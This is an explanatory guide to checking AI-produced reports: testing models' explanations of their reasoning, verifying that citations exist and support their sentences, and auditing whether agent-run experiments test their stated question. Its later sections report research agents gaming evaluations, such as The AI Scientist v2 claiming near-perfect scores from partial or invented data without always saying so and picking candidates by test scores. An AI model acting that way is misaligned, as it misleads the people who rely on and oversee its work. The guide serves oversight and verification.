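When the explanation names something in the prompt, the best first check is usually to edit that part of the prompt and rerun the model. Writing the edit takes a few minutes. An automated investigation by Karvonen's method costs about $1 to $2 with Claude Opus, and less than a tenth of that with a cheaper model. The checker still has to read the edits to make sure each one changed only what it was meant to.

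A prediction test takes more of people's time, but it is worth it if the library plans to use the explanation as a general rule, such as telling readers which requests will succeed. Internal descriptions make sense mainly when no edit can answer the question, such as whether a model suspected a test without saying so. They also take a lot of computing. Anthropic's autoencoders generate hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words) for each activation, so covering a 2,000-token transcript in full would take at least 400,000 tokens. Anthropic looks for recurring themes in the descriptions instead of relying on single claims, and tries to confirm its findings by other methods.

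| Test | What it costs the checker | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting new decisions | About an hour of people's time for 20 cases at a minute each (no explanation, the real one, a false one), plus writing the cases | Whether the real cause is something that usually goes along with the stated one |
| Editing the prompt | A few minutes per edit, or $1–2 for an automated investigation plus time to read it | How the model uses the detail, and whether other causes would have been enough |
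| Planting a hint | Many questions, each with and without the hint, and a reliable way to grade the reasoning | Whether the model admits to influences that nobody planted |
| Describing activations | Access to the model's activations, a trained tool and a second method to confirm the result | Whether the description is right about what the activation does |

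## Checking that a citation exists and supports its sentence

A citation is easier to check than a model's account of its own reasoning, because readers can open the cited paper but can't read the model's reasons directly. Checking a citation can still take anywhere from a few seconds to half an hour per sentence, so it helps to ask five questions, starting with the quickest to answer, and stop at the first failure.

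| Question | Quickest way to answer it | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Search for the title in a database of publications | Nobody ever wrote the paper |
| Is it the source named? | Compare the title, authors, year and link | The link opens a different paper |
| Is it on the topic? | Read the title and abstract | A paper on hospital beds cited for a claim about flower beds |
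| Does a passage establish the sentence? | Find the passage and compare the two | The source gives the figure for one town, the sentence for the country |
| Does the context change it? | Read the text around the passage, the methods and the limits | The passage states a view that the paper goes on to reject |

Only the last two questions are about the sentence. If a program finds that all 40 links in a report work, that answers only part of the first question.

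### Does the source exist?

Language models sometimes cite papers that don't exist, with plausible titles, authors and journals. Two audits published in May 2026 tried to count these fabricated citations.

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published their audit of fabricated references as a letter to *The Lancet*. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), their program checked 2,471,758 papers from January 2023 to mid-February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that 4,046 of the 97.1 million references checked were probably fake. That is only about one reference in 24,000, but the problem is growing quickly. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers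 in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one in 2,828 papers cited a non-existent reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

The other audit produced a far larger number. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central and the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social sciences). Their program searched two large databases for each title and matched 95.1%. A language model then removed references to non-academic sources and corrected badly extracted titles, leaving 1.54% unmatched. A Google Scholar search resolved some of those.

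Many of the references that still had no match were real. A small, steady share had failed to match before ChatGPT too, because of formatting errors or obscure publications. Zhao and colleagues therefore didn't label any single reference as invented. In essence, they subtracted the old rate from the new one:

hallucinated share = unmatched share now − unmatched share before language models

By August 2025 this excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. If the trends continued until December, the four collections received 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025.

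Zhao's team estimates that PubMed Central gained 8,140 fabricated references in August 2025 alone, about twice what Topaz's team found there in three years. Most of the gap probably comes from which references each team checked. Topaz's team checked only those with a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed gives each article it lists, and left out the other 23%. An invented paper has no number of its own, so fabricated references are likely to be much more common among those left out. Topaz's team also estimated how many of its flagged references were really fabricated but not how many fabrications it missed, a limitation mentioned in Practical Neurology's summary. It therefore seems safest to treat Topaz's count as a minimum. Zhao's estimate, on the other hand, would be too high if ordinary errors had also become more common after 2022.

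Zhao and colleagues found many papers with a small share of invented references and few papers full of them. A spot check of one report will probably miss a single invented reference, so a program should look up every reference in it.

A failed search is a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove that a citation is fake. In Zhao's audit, 4.9% of references failed the first match, which is more than ten times the excess Zhao later attributed to AI in three of the four collections.

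A successful search can also mislead, because Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries there that lead to no real publication. Their own method accepted a title if several papers cited it consistently, so it would have accepted an invented title that enough people had copied. The checker should therefore find the publisher's page or the paper itself.

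A well-known author's name doesn't show that a reference is real. When an invented reference named real researchers, they had published 68.8% more papers than the researchers named in comparable real references. The number of authors is a slightly better clue. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) examined 69,557 references from ten models and found that the fabricated ones had fewer authors, 1.81 on average. Accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.6% when at least three models agreed on a reference. That is a big improvement for someone collecting suggestions, but about one in 23 would still be wrong, and searching for a title takes less work than asking three models.

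### Is it the source named, and is it on the topic?

A reference can also combine real parts that don't belong together. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* page describes an editorial in a higher education journal with 31 references. At least nine cited articles that don't exist or gave the wrong journal or authors, and some credited real scholars with articles they hadn't written. Zhao's audit checked only titles, so it would have accepted a real title with the wrong author. Checking the author, year and journal too takes a few more seconds, and a program can do most of it.

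Checking that a link leads to the named source is separate from checking that the page supports the sentence. In *Prompt matters*, a study of chatbot answers about Peyronie's disease (a urological condition), two reviewers opened every source that a chatbot cited and recorded whether it was the one named and whether it contained the information. If a link leads to the wrong page but that page contains the information, the producer only has to correct the reference. It is worse when the link leads to the named page and the information isn't there, because a hurried checker who only confirms that the page is the right one will miss the error.

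You can reject a source on another subject by reading only its title and abstract. But being on the right subject is much weaker evidence that a source supports the sentence, because search engines are good at finding such pages. The earlier library report claimed, without a source, that most visitors leave a page that takes more than three seconds to load. A producer looking for a source now will find plenty of articles about slow pages and will be tempted to cite the first one that looks respectable.

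### How to measure support

The usual measures come from Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their cited passages, taken together, fully establish. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute something:

citation recall = supported sentences / sentences that need support

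citation precision = contributing citations / all citations

Suppose a report contains ten sentences that need support, and the cited passages fully support six of them. Recall is 6/10, or 60%. The report has twelve citations, ten of them in the six supported sentences. Nine of those ten contribute to the support. The tenth is irrelevant under Gao's definition, because its passage can't fully support the sentence alone and the sentence's other citations fully support it without that passage.

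The last two citations belong to unsupported sentences. The measure gives such citations no credit, because removing one can't weaken support that the sentence doesn't have. Precision is therefore 9/12, or 75%.

The lower the citation recall, the more of the report needs repair. Low precision mostly wastes the checker's time, since they have to open sources that add nothing.

The definition of precision can penalize a source that supports only part of a sentence. Suppose the sentence "The library opened in 1931 and got its glass roof in 1988" cites one source that gives both dates and another that gives only the date of the roof. The second source counts as irrelevant because it can't support the whole sentence and the first source can do so alone, even though the second does support the claim about the roof. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method overlooks partial support. *ALiiCE*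 (2024) shows a similar case and proposes judging each fact in a sentence separately. That also helps with recall, because otherwise a sentence with four supported facts and one unsupported fact scores zero.

Neither measure shows whether a report is right or useful. In Gao's tests, copying the top search result and citing it earned almost perfect scores on both. A sentence can also match its source exactly but be false because the source is wrong.

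Gao and colleagues used a language model trained to decide whether one text establishes what another says, so that they didn't have to pay people for every judgment. It agreed with human judgments 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. That is accurate enough to compare two systems over thousands of sentences, but not to confirm that a single sentence is supported.

### How often people get it wrong

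Citations failed to support their claims long before language models existed. In research on medical publishing, a "quotation error" is a claim that misrepresents its cited source, whether or not it quotes any words. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) combined 46 studies that had checked about 32,000 claims against their cited sources. They estimate that 16.9% of claims misrepresented the source to some degree and 8.0% did so seriously, which usually means that the source doesn't support the claim at all.

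One minor error was a reference to "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. A serious one was the claim that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder. The sources cited for that claim never mentioned the syndrome.

The rate of quotation errors varies widely between studies, and a new study could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%. It also depends on what researchers count. Jergas and Baethge's earlier review, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (2015), put the total at 25.4%. When they recounted the older studies by their new method, which allows for papers that cite one reference several times, the figure was 17.0%. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* also counted errors per cited claim and got 14.5%. The higher figure in the 2015 review therefore doesn't show that authors have since become more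 careful, and there is no sign of improvement since the 1980s.

The claims in these studies date from 1984 to 2022, so almost none could have been written with ChatGPT. Serious errors of support affected 8.0% of claims, about thirty times Zhao's estimate of the rate of invented references in PubMed Central. The comparison is rough because one figure counts claims and the other counts references. Still, checking only that every reference exists addresses the smaller problem, as does a rule such as arXiv's ban for authors who submit invented references. Zhao and colleagues say much the same about their own audit, and describe real citations attached to claims they don't support as more prevalent than invented references.

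### How often AI reports get it wrong

Deep research systems are AI agents that search the web and write long reports with citations. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write such reports for 130 research questions. They checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, more than 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the pages were relevant, but the share of claims that the cited pages supported ranged from only 38.9% for GPT-5 Mini to 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5.

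More searching made the result worse. Onweller and colleagues varied the number of tool calls (searches and similar actions) that two models could make, with these results on the fact check:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average fall was about 42 percentage points, but GPT-5.4 fell by 62 and Claude Opus 4.6 by 22. The links and topics stayed almost as good as before, so a reader who checks only those would miss the fall. Onweller and colleagues attribute it to information overload, where a model mixes up which page said what more easily as it reads more pages.

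That is plausible, but the scoring may explain part of it. The program compared each sentence with each of its citations separately. If a sentence combines facts from three pages and cites all three, each comparison can fail even though the pages together support the sentence. Gao's recall would count that sentence as supported. Reports based on more searching probably contain more such sentences. The program also applied a citation at the end of a passage to the earlier uncited sentences, though the writer may not have meant it to cover them.

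The judge was an AI model. To calibrate it, the researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgments by hand, which is few for a study of this size. For the check on topic, the judge saw only the first 5,000 characters of each page, about two printed pages. All the authors work at PricewaterhouseCoopers, a consultancy that advises companies on technology, and the ranking of models would be more convincing if an academic group reproduced it. These limits are reasons to trust the exact percentages less, but they don't eliminate the gap between working links and supported claims. Both models in the table now have successors.

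A similar result comes from medicine, where the SourceCheckup project tested whether the sources chatbots cited supported their statements. According to the summary in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, valid links did not ensure fully supported answers, even for models that retrieved sources before answering.

### Where the errors enter

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, looked inside three open-source deep research systems. In each, a searcher agent shortens web pages, a researcher agent writes notes from the results, and an orchestrator agent assembles the final report. Hirsch and colleagues compared what an agent wrote with what it had received, and sorted the faults into four types:

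- Nothing the agent received fully supports the sentence (a hallucination).
- The sentence relies on material that already lacked a citation.
- The material had a citation, but the agent dropped it.
- The agent kept some of the citations the sentence needs and lost others.

Citation recall in the final reports was poor, at 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final report were traced to the orchestrator, even though 70.8% of the researcher's sentences had a fault and only 30.9% of the orchestrator's did. One reason is that many of the researcher's faulty notes never reach the report. Another is that the tracing rule starts at the orchestrator and stops at the first fault it finds. If the researcher got something wrong and the orchestrator then also lost a citation, the rule attributes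 the error only to the orchestrator.

Different types of error need different repairs. About 70% of the errors by AI-Q's orchestrator were citation faults, where the material did support the sentence. Such a sentence may well be true, and the missing source is probably in the agent's log. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the errors were hallucinations, often a precise statistic attached to a source that doesn't contain it, and the checker has to remove those sentences.

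Word-for-word extracts from a single page were the most reliable material in AI-Q, with faults in only 3.8%. Hirsch and colleagues therefore tried giving the orchestrator those extracts instead of the researcher's notes. Separately, they tried telling it not to use information without citations. On 50 questions, recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% with the extracts and to 69.6% with the instruction, while a general score for report quality stayed the same.

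The standard errors are between 3 and 4 points, so a gain of 5 points could be chance, although Hirsch and colleagues call these improvements substantial. The rise in precision from 87.6% to 94.1% with the extracts is somewhat stronger evidence. The instruction is one sentence long, so there is little to lose by adding it.

Their judge was again an AI model, and they tested it against people on 50 sentences. It chose the same label as the people in 76% of cases. Some of the disagreements were only about the type of fault, so 76% understates how well it separates good sentences from bad. The people needed about ten minutes per sentence. At that speed, a report with 120 claims would take 20 hours. Their task was harder than an ordinary citation check because they had to search everything the agent had received, but they presumably spent much of the time finding the relevant passage, which the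 producer can do for the checker.

### Writing from the quotation

Most people who add citations to a finished text start from the sentence and look for a source that fits. Gao and colleagues tested this approach with ChatGPT in 2023. Citation recall on one set of questions was 26.7% when the model answered from memory and a program then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence, compared with 73.6% when the model received passages first and wrote from them. The answers were about equally correct with both methods, but those with citations added afterward were harder for readers to check.

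Quotation-first writing takes the better order further. The producer, or the AI system working for them, goes through these steps for each sentence that needs a source:

1. Copy the exact words that will carry the claim.
2. Store them with the title, an identifier or link, the page or paragraph, and a saved copy of the source.
3. Write the sentence from those words.
4. Have a program confirm that the words appear in the saved copy.
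5. Have a person judge whether the sentence follows from them.

The fourth step is ordinary text search. The program should ignore layout differences, such as extra spaces, line breaks and the shape of quotation marks, and require everything else to match exactly. Looser matching is risky because a program that accepts a 95% match will pass a 100-character quotation that has lost the word "not" and a space, since 96% of its characters are still there. If the producer has left words out of the middle of a quotation, the program should search for each piece separately and the checker should read the source text between them.

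An agent that supplies both the quotation and the saved copy of the source could get either wrong, so the program should download the source itself, or the checker should compare a few of the saved copies with the originals.

Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues (2026), in *Show Your Work*, tested whether quotations that match a source also support the answers they are attached to. They gave three models the titles and abstracts of 200 cancer trials and asked whether each trial had admitted patients with localised disease, metastatic disease or both. The models had to back each answer with a word-for-word quotation, but could decline to answer. A program checked the quotations against the source text and found a valid one in 83.3% to 91.2% of runs, depending on the model. Where there was a valid quotation, a second AI system judged that it supported the answer in only 48.0% to 78.8% of cases.

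A real quotation, like a real paper, can fail to support the claim it is cited for. Some of these failures may have been unavoidable, because an answer such as "localised disease only" can depend on what the abstract leaves out, which no quotation can show. Keeping only the answers with a supporting quotation left fewer answers, but they were more accurate. Asking for quotations also made the models answer slightly less often, with the share of answers falling from 98.3% to 92.8% for Gemini 3 Flash and by less than two percentage points for the other two.

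A stricter version removes the paraphrase. *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Kovacs, Schmitt and Recski, 2025) describes a system that answers questions from clinical notes by picking out the relevant sentences, writing a template for the answer, and filling the gaps with those sentences unchanged. Kovacs and colleagues say that this prevents hallucinations. It does prevent invented wording in the filled gaps, but the system can still pick the wrong sentences or introduce them misleadingly. A long report written this way would also be tiresome to read, and quoting only the few sentences that the argument depends on is probably enough.

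The checker still has to judge whether the quotation supports the sentence. In the CSIRO experiment on passages, people checked answers in about a quarter less time with the passage than with the full article, which gives some idea of how much time having the right text can save. The checker can compare the quotation and the sentence quickly by looking at who or what was studied, the number and its unit, the period, and the strength of the verb. For example, "was associated with" in the quotation doesn't support "reduces" in the sentence, and a survey of librarians doesn't support a claim about libraries.

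### What the quotation leaves out

An accurate quotation can mislead when it is read out of context. Hirsch and colleagues checked whether the full page supported each extract in two of their systems, and found that 3.8% of extracts failed in AI-Q and 6.4% in MS-Agent. The failed extracts all consisted of words that were on the page, so a text search would have found them all.

Reading the paragraphs before and after the cited passage will expose many misreadings, for example when an author describes a view in order to reject it. Checking whether the source established the claim or took it from somewhere else takes a little longer. Baethge and Jergas put such second-hand citations at 5.3%, and many researchers count them as errors because the reader doesn't find the original evidence. A review article may be fine for a textbook fact, but for a number the argument depends on, the checker should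 follow the reference to the original study.

The source must also be good enough for its purpose. *When fluency outpaces provenance* treats this separately from whether the source exists and supports the sentence, and suggests looking at the study's design, age and population, and the institution behind it. A small survey from 2009 can fully support a sentence about its findings but be too small and too old to justify redesigning a website today.

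Here is how the whole check works on one sentence. Suppose a report on scientific journals contains the following:

> Peer reviewers fail to notice 85% of invented references.

The citation to Zhao's audit doesn't support the sentence it is attached to, although a link checker, a reference checker and a text search would all pass it. The paper exists, the authors and title are right, and it is about invented references in the scientific literature. The stored quotation, that "85.3% of them persist into the published record", is in the paper word for word.

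The quotation is about references that stayed in a paper from preprint to publication, while the sentence is about what reviewers noticed. Zhao and colleagues compared the two versions but did not examine reviewers' reports. A reviewer might have flagged a suspicious reference that the author then left in, and many reviewers may never have looked at the reference list because nobody asked them to.

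The sample also weakens the claim. The researchers followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and later appeared in PubMed Central. This leaves out any paper that a journal rejected for invented references and no other journal published, so reviewers might catch many more than 15% of invented references. The figure also comes from biology alone.

The source does support this sentence: "In biology preprints that journals later published, about 85% of the references that researchers estimate to be invented were still in the published version." The checker then has to see whether the report's argument holds with the corrected sentence. If the report used the original sentence to show that reviewers are careless, it no longer has evidence for that point. If it used the sentence to recommend that journals check references automatically before publication, the corrected version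 supports the recommendation nearly as well, because the invented references were published regardless of who missed them.

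## Checking that an experiment tests its stated question

A reviewer checking a citation compares a claim with evidence that someone else gathered. When an AI agent runs an experiment, it produces both the claim and the evidence, and the two can match even if the experiment answered a different question from the one stated.

Suppose a library wants to know whether its new search page makes readers borrow more books. An agent counts how many searches end in a click on each page, finds 9% more clicks on the new one, and reports that the new page increases borrowing. The code runs, the 9% figure is correct, and the results table agrees with the text, but the agent never measured how many books readers borrowed.

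A checker can find most mismatches between an experiment and its stated question by writing down six lines from the report: the question, the prediction, what the experimenter changed, what they measured, what they compared it with, and the conclusion. The fault is wherever a line doesn't follow from the lines above it.

### Where the chain usually breaks

| Link | In a sound library experiment | Usual break | Quickest sign |
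|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the new page make readers borrow more? | The agent answers an easier question | The introduction and the conclusion name different things, such as loans and clicks |
| Prediction | Loans per visitor will rise | Any result would have fitted | Nobody can say what failure would have looked like |
| Change | The search page and nothing else | Several changes at once | The two versions differ by more than the named change |
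| Measure | Loans per visitor | A proxy, or a score on leaked test data | The measure could rise while the real aim fails, or the score is too good |
| Comparison | The old page, in the same weeks | An untuned baseline | The new version had many rounds of adjustment and the old one had none |
| Conclusion | Readers at the branches in the trial borrow more | Wider than the sample | The conclusion covers more places or people than the trial did |

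Agents often change several things at once, because rewriting half a program takes them little effort. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe their system of research agents, XCIENTIST, which designed a memory for AI assistants. The new memory raised a score for agreement with reference answers from 0.306 to 0.391 and cut the amount of text per question by 64%. But it differed from the old one in how it stored and selected notes, and XCIENTIST never completed the tests that switch off one part at a time, so the gain can be attributed only to the design as a whole.

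When researchers run such tests, they can find that a component contributes little. In a traffic-forecasting project, XCIENTIST found that removing a filter from its design changed the average error by only 0.0019. Removing the filter's replacement raised the error by 0.0042, about an eighth of the final model's total improvement of 0.032.

An implausibly high score is the quickest sign of trouble with the test data, the examples that researchers keep out of training to score a method on cases it hasn't seen. If those examples leak into training, the method can memorise the answers. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested for this in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. They gave an invented puzzle about sequences of coloured shapes to two systems that write whole research papers, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the answers in the test data,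 so even a perfect method should have scored only about 80% or 70%.

In four of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported a score between 97% and 100%. In those runs, it had used only part of the data or made up its own, but it had not looked at the test data. Its papers didn't always mention the partial or made-up data. An impossible score is therefore a good reason to check the data, but it doesn't show what went wrong.

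The same two systems often chose their measures and test sets for reasons unrelated to the question. Luo and colleagues offered two equally valid measures. Agent Laboratory reported only one of them in all 20 runs where the instructions listed that one first, but reported both in 17 of the 20 runs where it was listed second. The AI Scientist v2 used neither in 16 of 40 runs. When the systems had to pick four of 20 test sets, Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of its selections. The AI Scientist v2 took 47% of its choices from the easiest group when it could see the best previous score on each set, and 18% when it couldn't. Asking the producer for the reason behind each choice takes a minute and may reveal that an option was chosen because it was first on the list.

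An average can make a conclusion seem broader than the results support. XCIENTIST also designed a method for solving equations that describe how heat spreads, and over six versions its average rank on three problems improved from 6.33 to 2.33. The final version had the lowest error on two problems, but on the third its error was 0.151, compared with 0.007 for an existing method. The claim in the records was correctly limited to the first two problems, but a reader who saw only the average rank would have expected a better method for all three.

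### One agent's study, link by link

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides a real case to which we can apply the whole chain. The researchers gave an agent the central questions of two machine-learning papers that were not yet public, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had graphics processors for its experiments. The original authors then graded its papers as they would grade submissions to a leading conference.

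One question was whether developers can treat a chatbot's personality as a set of separate traits and adjust each one by changing the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Another was whether such a change affects behaviour that the training didn't target. Both questions are clear, and David Africa, a co-author, found the agent's first hypotheses close to those his own team had started with.

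The agent tested whether training a model on the style of a trait would also lead it to act harmfully. It found no harmful actions, but it had not managed to produce harmful behaviour at all. Africa suspected that the main reason was its training texts, which were few and partly written by the agent. Because the test could hardly have come out positive, its negative result is very little evidence about traits. The AI reviewer that the agent consulted made the same point and called the finding "close to definitional".

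To make a model more cheerful, for example, the agent trained it further on cheerful text. As a control, it compared the resulting change in the weights with random changes. But any further training alters a model, so Africa also wanted a control model trained on ordinary instructions. Without one, the checker can't tell which effects come from the trait and which from extra training of any kind.

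The main measure was the share of generated words that appeared on a list of words typical of the trait. Africa called this potentially circular. A model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words, and so score as more cheerful, even if it is no more cheerful in any way a user would notice. The agent also used AI models as judges, but only to confirm some of the runs.

The agent did best on the comparison. It had expected that changing the model's weights would control traits better than steering, which alters the model's internal activity while it runs. When the agent gave steering the same training budget, the advantage disappeared. The agent reported the result even though it overturned the paper's main claim.

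The conclusion rested on five traits the agent had picked by hand: formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical. When it extended the study to ten traits, the results did not hold up. Africa would have preferred traits from an established scheme, such as the five broad dimensions psychologists use, because a researcher who picks traits by hand can end up with ones that happen to work.

Africa gave the paper 2 out of 6, a rejection. He also complained that its dense, heavily hedged writing hid what the agent had done, which makes each of these links harder to check.

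The other paper received 1 out of 6. Its question was how to raise an alarm when a kind of model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. The agent was supposed to use information from inside the model. It tried a handful of internal signals, found that none beat methods that ignore the model's internals, and concluded that no internal signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "proof by example".

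The comparison was also weak. The agent had written its own version of a rival method even though the original code was public, and Nguyen asked why. The agent's proposed alarm beat that version on artificial changes to the data, scoring 0.76 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. The alarm's score fell to 0.60 on real changes, and the agent reported no comparison with the rival there.

In both projects the agents did all the engineering without help. They ran hundreds of experiments, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results in their papers. But the experimental design failed. The agent in the personality study planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other agent rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours. Both ended with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

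Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. The graders had also spent months on their own answers to the same questions, and some of the lead researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But the AI reviewers that the agents consulted had no competing paper to defend, and they raised most of the same objections. A rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol also reproduced most of the failures, though it found real data with a natural change in it. The two rejections look sound, but they don't show how often agents fail at such questions. The team plans to test newer models.

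### The best of ten useless variants

Selecting the best of several results can produce an apparent improvement even when every step of the experiment looks right. Suppose random choices in training make a method's score vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. An agent tries ten variants of the method, none of which has any real effect, and reports the best one. On average, the reported score will beat the baseline's average by about 1.5 points.

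The size of this false gain depends on the number of variants and on s, the standard deviation:

expected false gain = m × s

If the scores are independent and follow a normal distribution, m takes these values:

| Variants tried | m |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

A reported gain of 1.2 points from the best of ten variants is therefore smaller than the gain expected from luck alone. A significance test doesn't help if the agent tests each variant separately, because at the usual 5% level, at least one of ten useless variants will pass about 40% of the time.

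The checker needs to know how many variants the agent tried and how much the score varies when only the random choices change, but papers often omit both numbers. The best check is to rerun the winning variant several times on test data that played no part in choosing it. A gain that came only from luck will then shrink to about zero on average. Rerunning it with new random choices on the old test data is a weaker check, because the variant may have won by happening to suit those examples.

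Human researchers also pick their best results, but each attempt takes them time. An agent can try a hundred variants overnight, and some systems select on test scores by design. Luo and colleagues demonstrated this selection by swapping the test scores within sets of five candidate experiments, so that the candidate with the best results in training and validation (the data used for making choices) had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would have chosen the same candidates as before the swap.

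With the original scores, The AI Scientist v2 chose the best candidate 82% of the time and never chose the worst. After the swap, it chose the originally best candidate 31.5% of the time and the originally worst 49% of the time. Agent Laboratory shifted less. Its choice of the originally best candidate fell from 78.5% to 43.5%, and its choice of the originally worst rose from 1% to 10%. Anyone who rejects a candidate because its test score collapsed, as a careful person might, has used the test data to make a choice and needs new data for the final score.

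### Why the checker needs the logs

A paper can report the best of ten results without mentioning the other nine. Luo and colleagues measured how much this matters by asking an AI auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to look for four faults: badly chosen test sets, leaked test data, misused measures, and selection on test scores. For each fault, they assembled 200 research projects, half of which had that fault. The auditor saw either the paper alone or the paper with the code and logs of every run.

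| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that were right | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Miss rate | 53.0% | 21.7% |
| False alarm rate | 44.3% | 30.0% |

With only the paper, the auditor was about as accurate as chance. Adding the logs and code improved accuracy significantly for all four faults, most of all for leaked test data, where accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80.0%.

Part of this gap comes from how the researchers built the test. Leaks and misused measures were rare or absent in the real projects, so Luo and colleagues planted them. For the leaks, they describe changing the code and the logs but not the paper, so no reader or model could have found the leaks from the paper alone. Real leaks can also be missing from the paper, because an agent that mixes up its data by mistake won't describe the mistake. The auditor got the logs and the code together, so the figures don't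 show how much each contributed. A stronger model would probably do better with the full record.

The auditor still couldn't work alone. If ten projects in a hundred had a given fault, it would catch about eight and wrongly flag 27 of the other 90.

Most research systems don't supply the records needed to check their experiments. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the run logs or the seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. Code alone shows how an experiment could run, but not how many times the agent ran it before getting the result in the paper.

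### Records that tie the idea to the code and the claim

A claim record points to the evidence for a claim, but if the experiment changes while it is under way, the record may point to the wrong version. In XCIENTIST's traffic project, the plan was to keep an existing forecasting model and add corrections to its predictions. The first program instead replaced the model, and did worse. If the agent had reported that result as a test of the corrections, the numbers would have been right, but they would not have supported a conclusion about the corrections, because the program had not tested the planned method. Later versions restored the original model.

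Wang and colleagues call such a mismatch "claim drift" if it remains unresolved while the agent presents the claim as supported. It can occur between a source and the idea it is supposed to justify, between the idea and the code, or between the experiment and the conclusion. A change of plan is not drift if the agent updates the description and the conclusion to match.

To prevent drift, XCIENTIST stores the source passages behind each idea, records each part of a design separately with a proposed test, and specifies in advance which comparisons and output files each stage must produce. A separate agent checks the files before the work continues. Wang and colleagues had an AI model audit claims from XCIENTIST and three other systems on the same three research tasks. The totals below are sums of their published counts, in which a claim can appear more than once if it needed several kinds of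 support.

| | XCIENTIST | The three other systems |
|---|---|---|
| Claims checked | 362 | 344 |
| Confirmed mismatches in the first audit | 3 | 14 |
| Too little evidence to decide | 26 | 172 |
| Confirmed mismatches after a wider search | 4 | 48 |
| Still undecided after a wider search | 3 | 25 |

In the first audit, nearly all of XCIENTIST's advantage came from the auditor being able to decide more of its claims, and confirmed mismatches were rare for every system. A stronger model with web access then rechecked the undecided claims and found support for most of them, including 113 of the 172 from the other systems, so the first audit had mainly measured how easy the evidence was to find. Evidence that is easy to find helps a checker with limited time. The wider search also found 34 more mismatches among the other systems' claims and only one more among XCIENTIST's, which suggests that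 good records also go with fewer errors.

The study has clear weaknesses as evidence for the method. The researchers who ran it also built the winning system, and AI models made most of the judgments. When people reviewed 20 selected labels, they changed six, all to "supported", partly because they found evidence that the auditor hadn't seen. Each system was judged on its own claims, which differed in content. The comparison also has the same fault as the memory experiment, because it doesn't distinguish the effect of the stored passages from that of the separate checking agent or any other part.

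### Claims that a program can test

Some claims are precise enough for a program to check against the results. *From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) presents ARATest, a software library that does this. For each claim, a person or, more often, an AI agent writes a declaration that specifies the two quantities to compare, the cases that count, the direction of the difference and a rule for rounding. Fixed code then checks the declaration against the numbers and returns "holds", "violated" or "inconclusive", along with the figures that determined the result.

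The list of cases matters most. In one example, a paper about image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories, claims that a measure called LCA distance predicts a classifier's accuracy on unfamiliar pictures better than its ordinary accuracy score does. The claim covers four named collections of pictures. On one of them, the correlation is 0.956 for LCA distance and 0.522 for ordinary accuracy, which fits the claim. On a fifth collection, which the paper explicitly excludes, ordinary accuracy predicts better, with a correlation of 0.980 against 0.582. A program that tested all five would wrongly reject the claim. ARATest tests the four, reports that the claim holds, and notes the fifth as a stated limit. If the paper had claimed a general rule without mentioning the exception, ARATest would have reported an overclaim, which is the last break in the chain.

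He, Liu and Chen tried this on 243 claims from 33 research records. Only 54 could be turned into faithful declarations with all the necessary evidence. ARATest decided 40 of those, finding that 32 held and eight did not. Two of the eight failures came from errors in published papers, where the text contradicted the paper's table, and the papers' authors confirmed both errors. Another four came from mistakes in converting papers into ARATest's input format.

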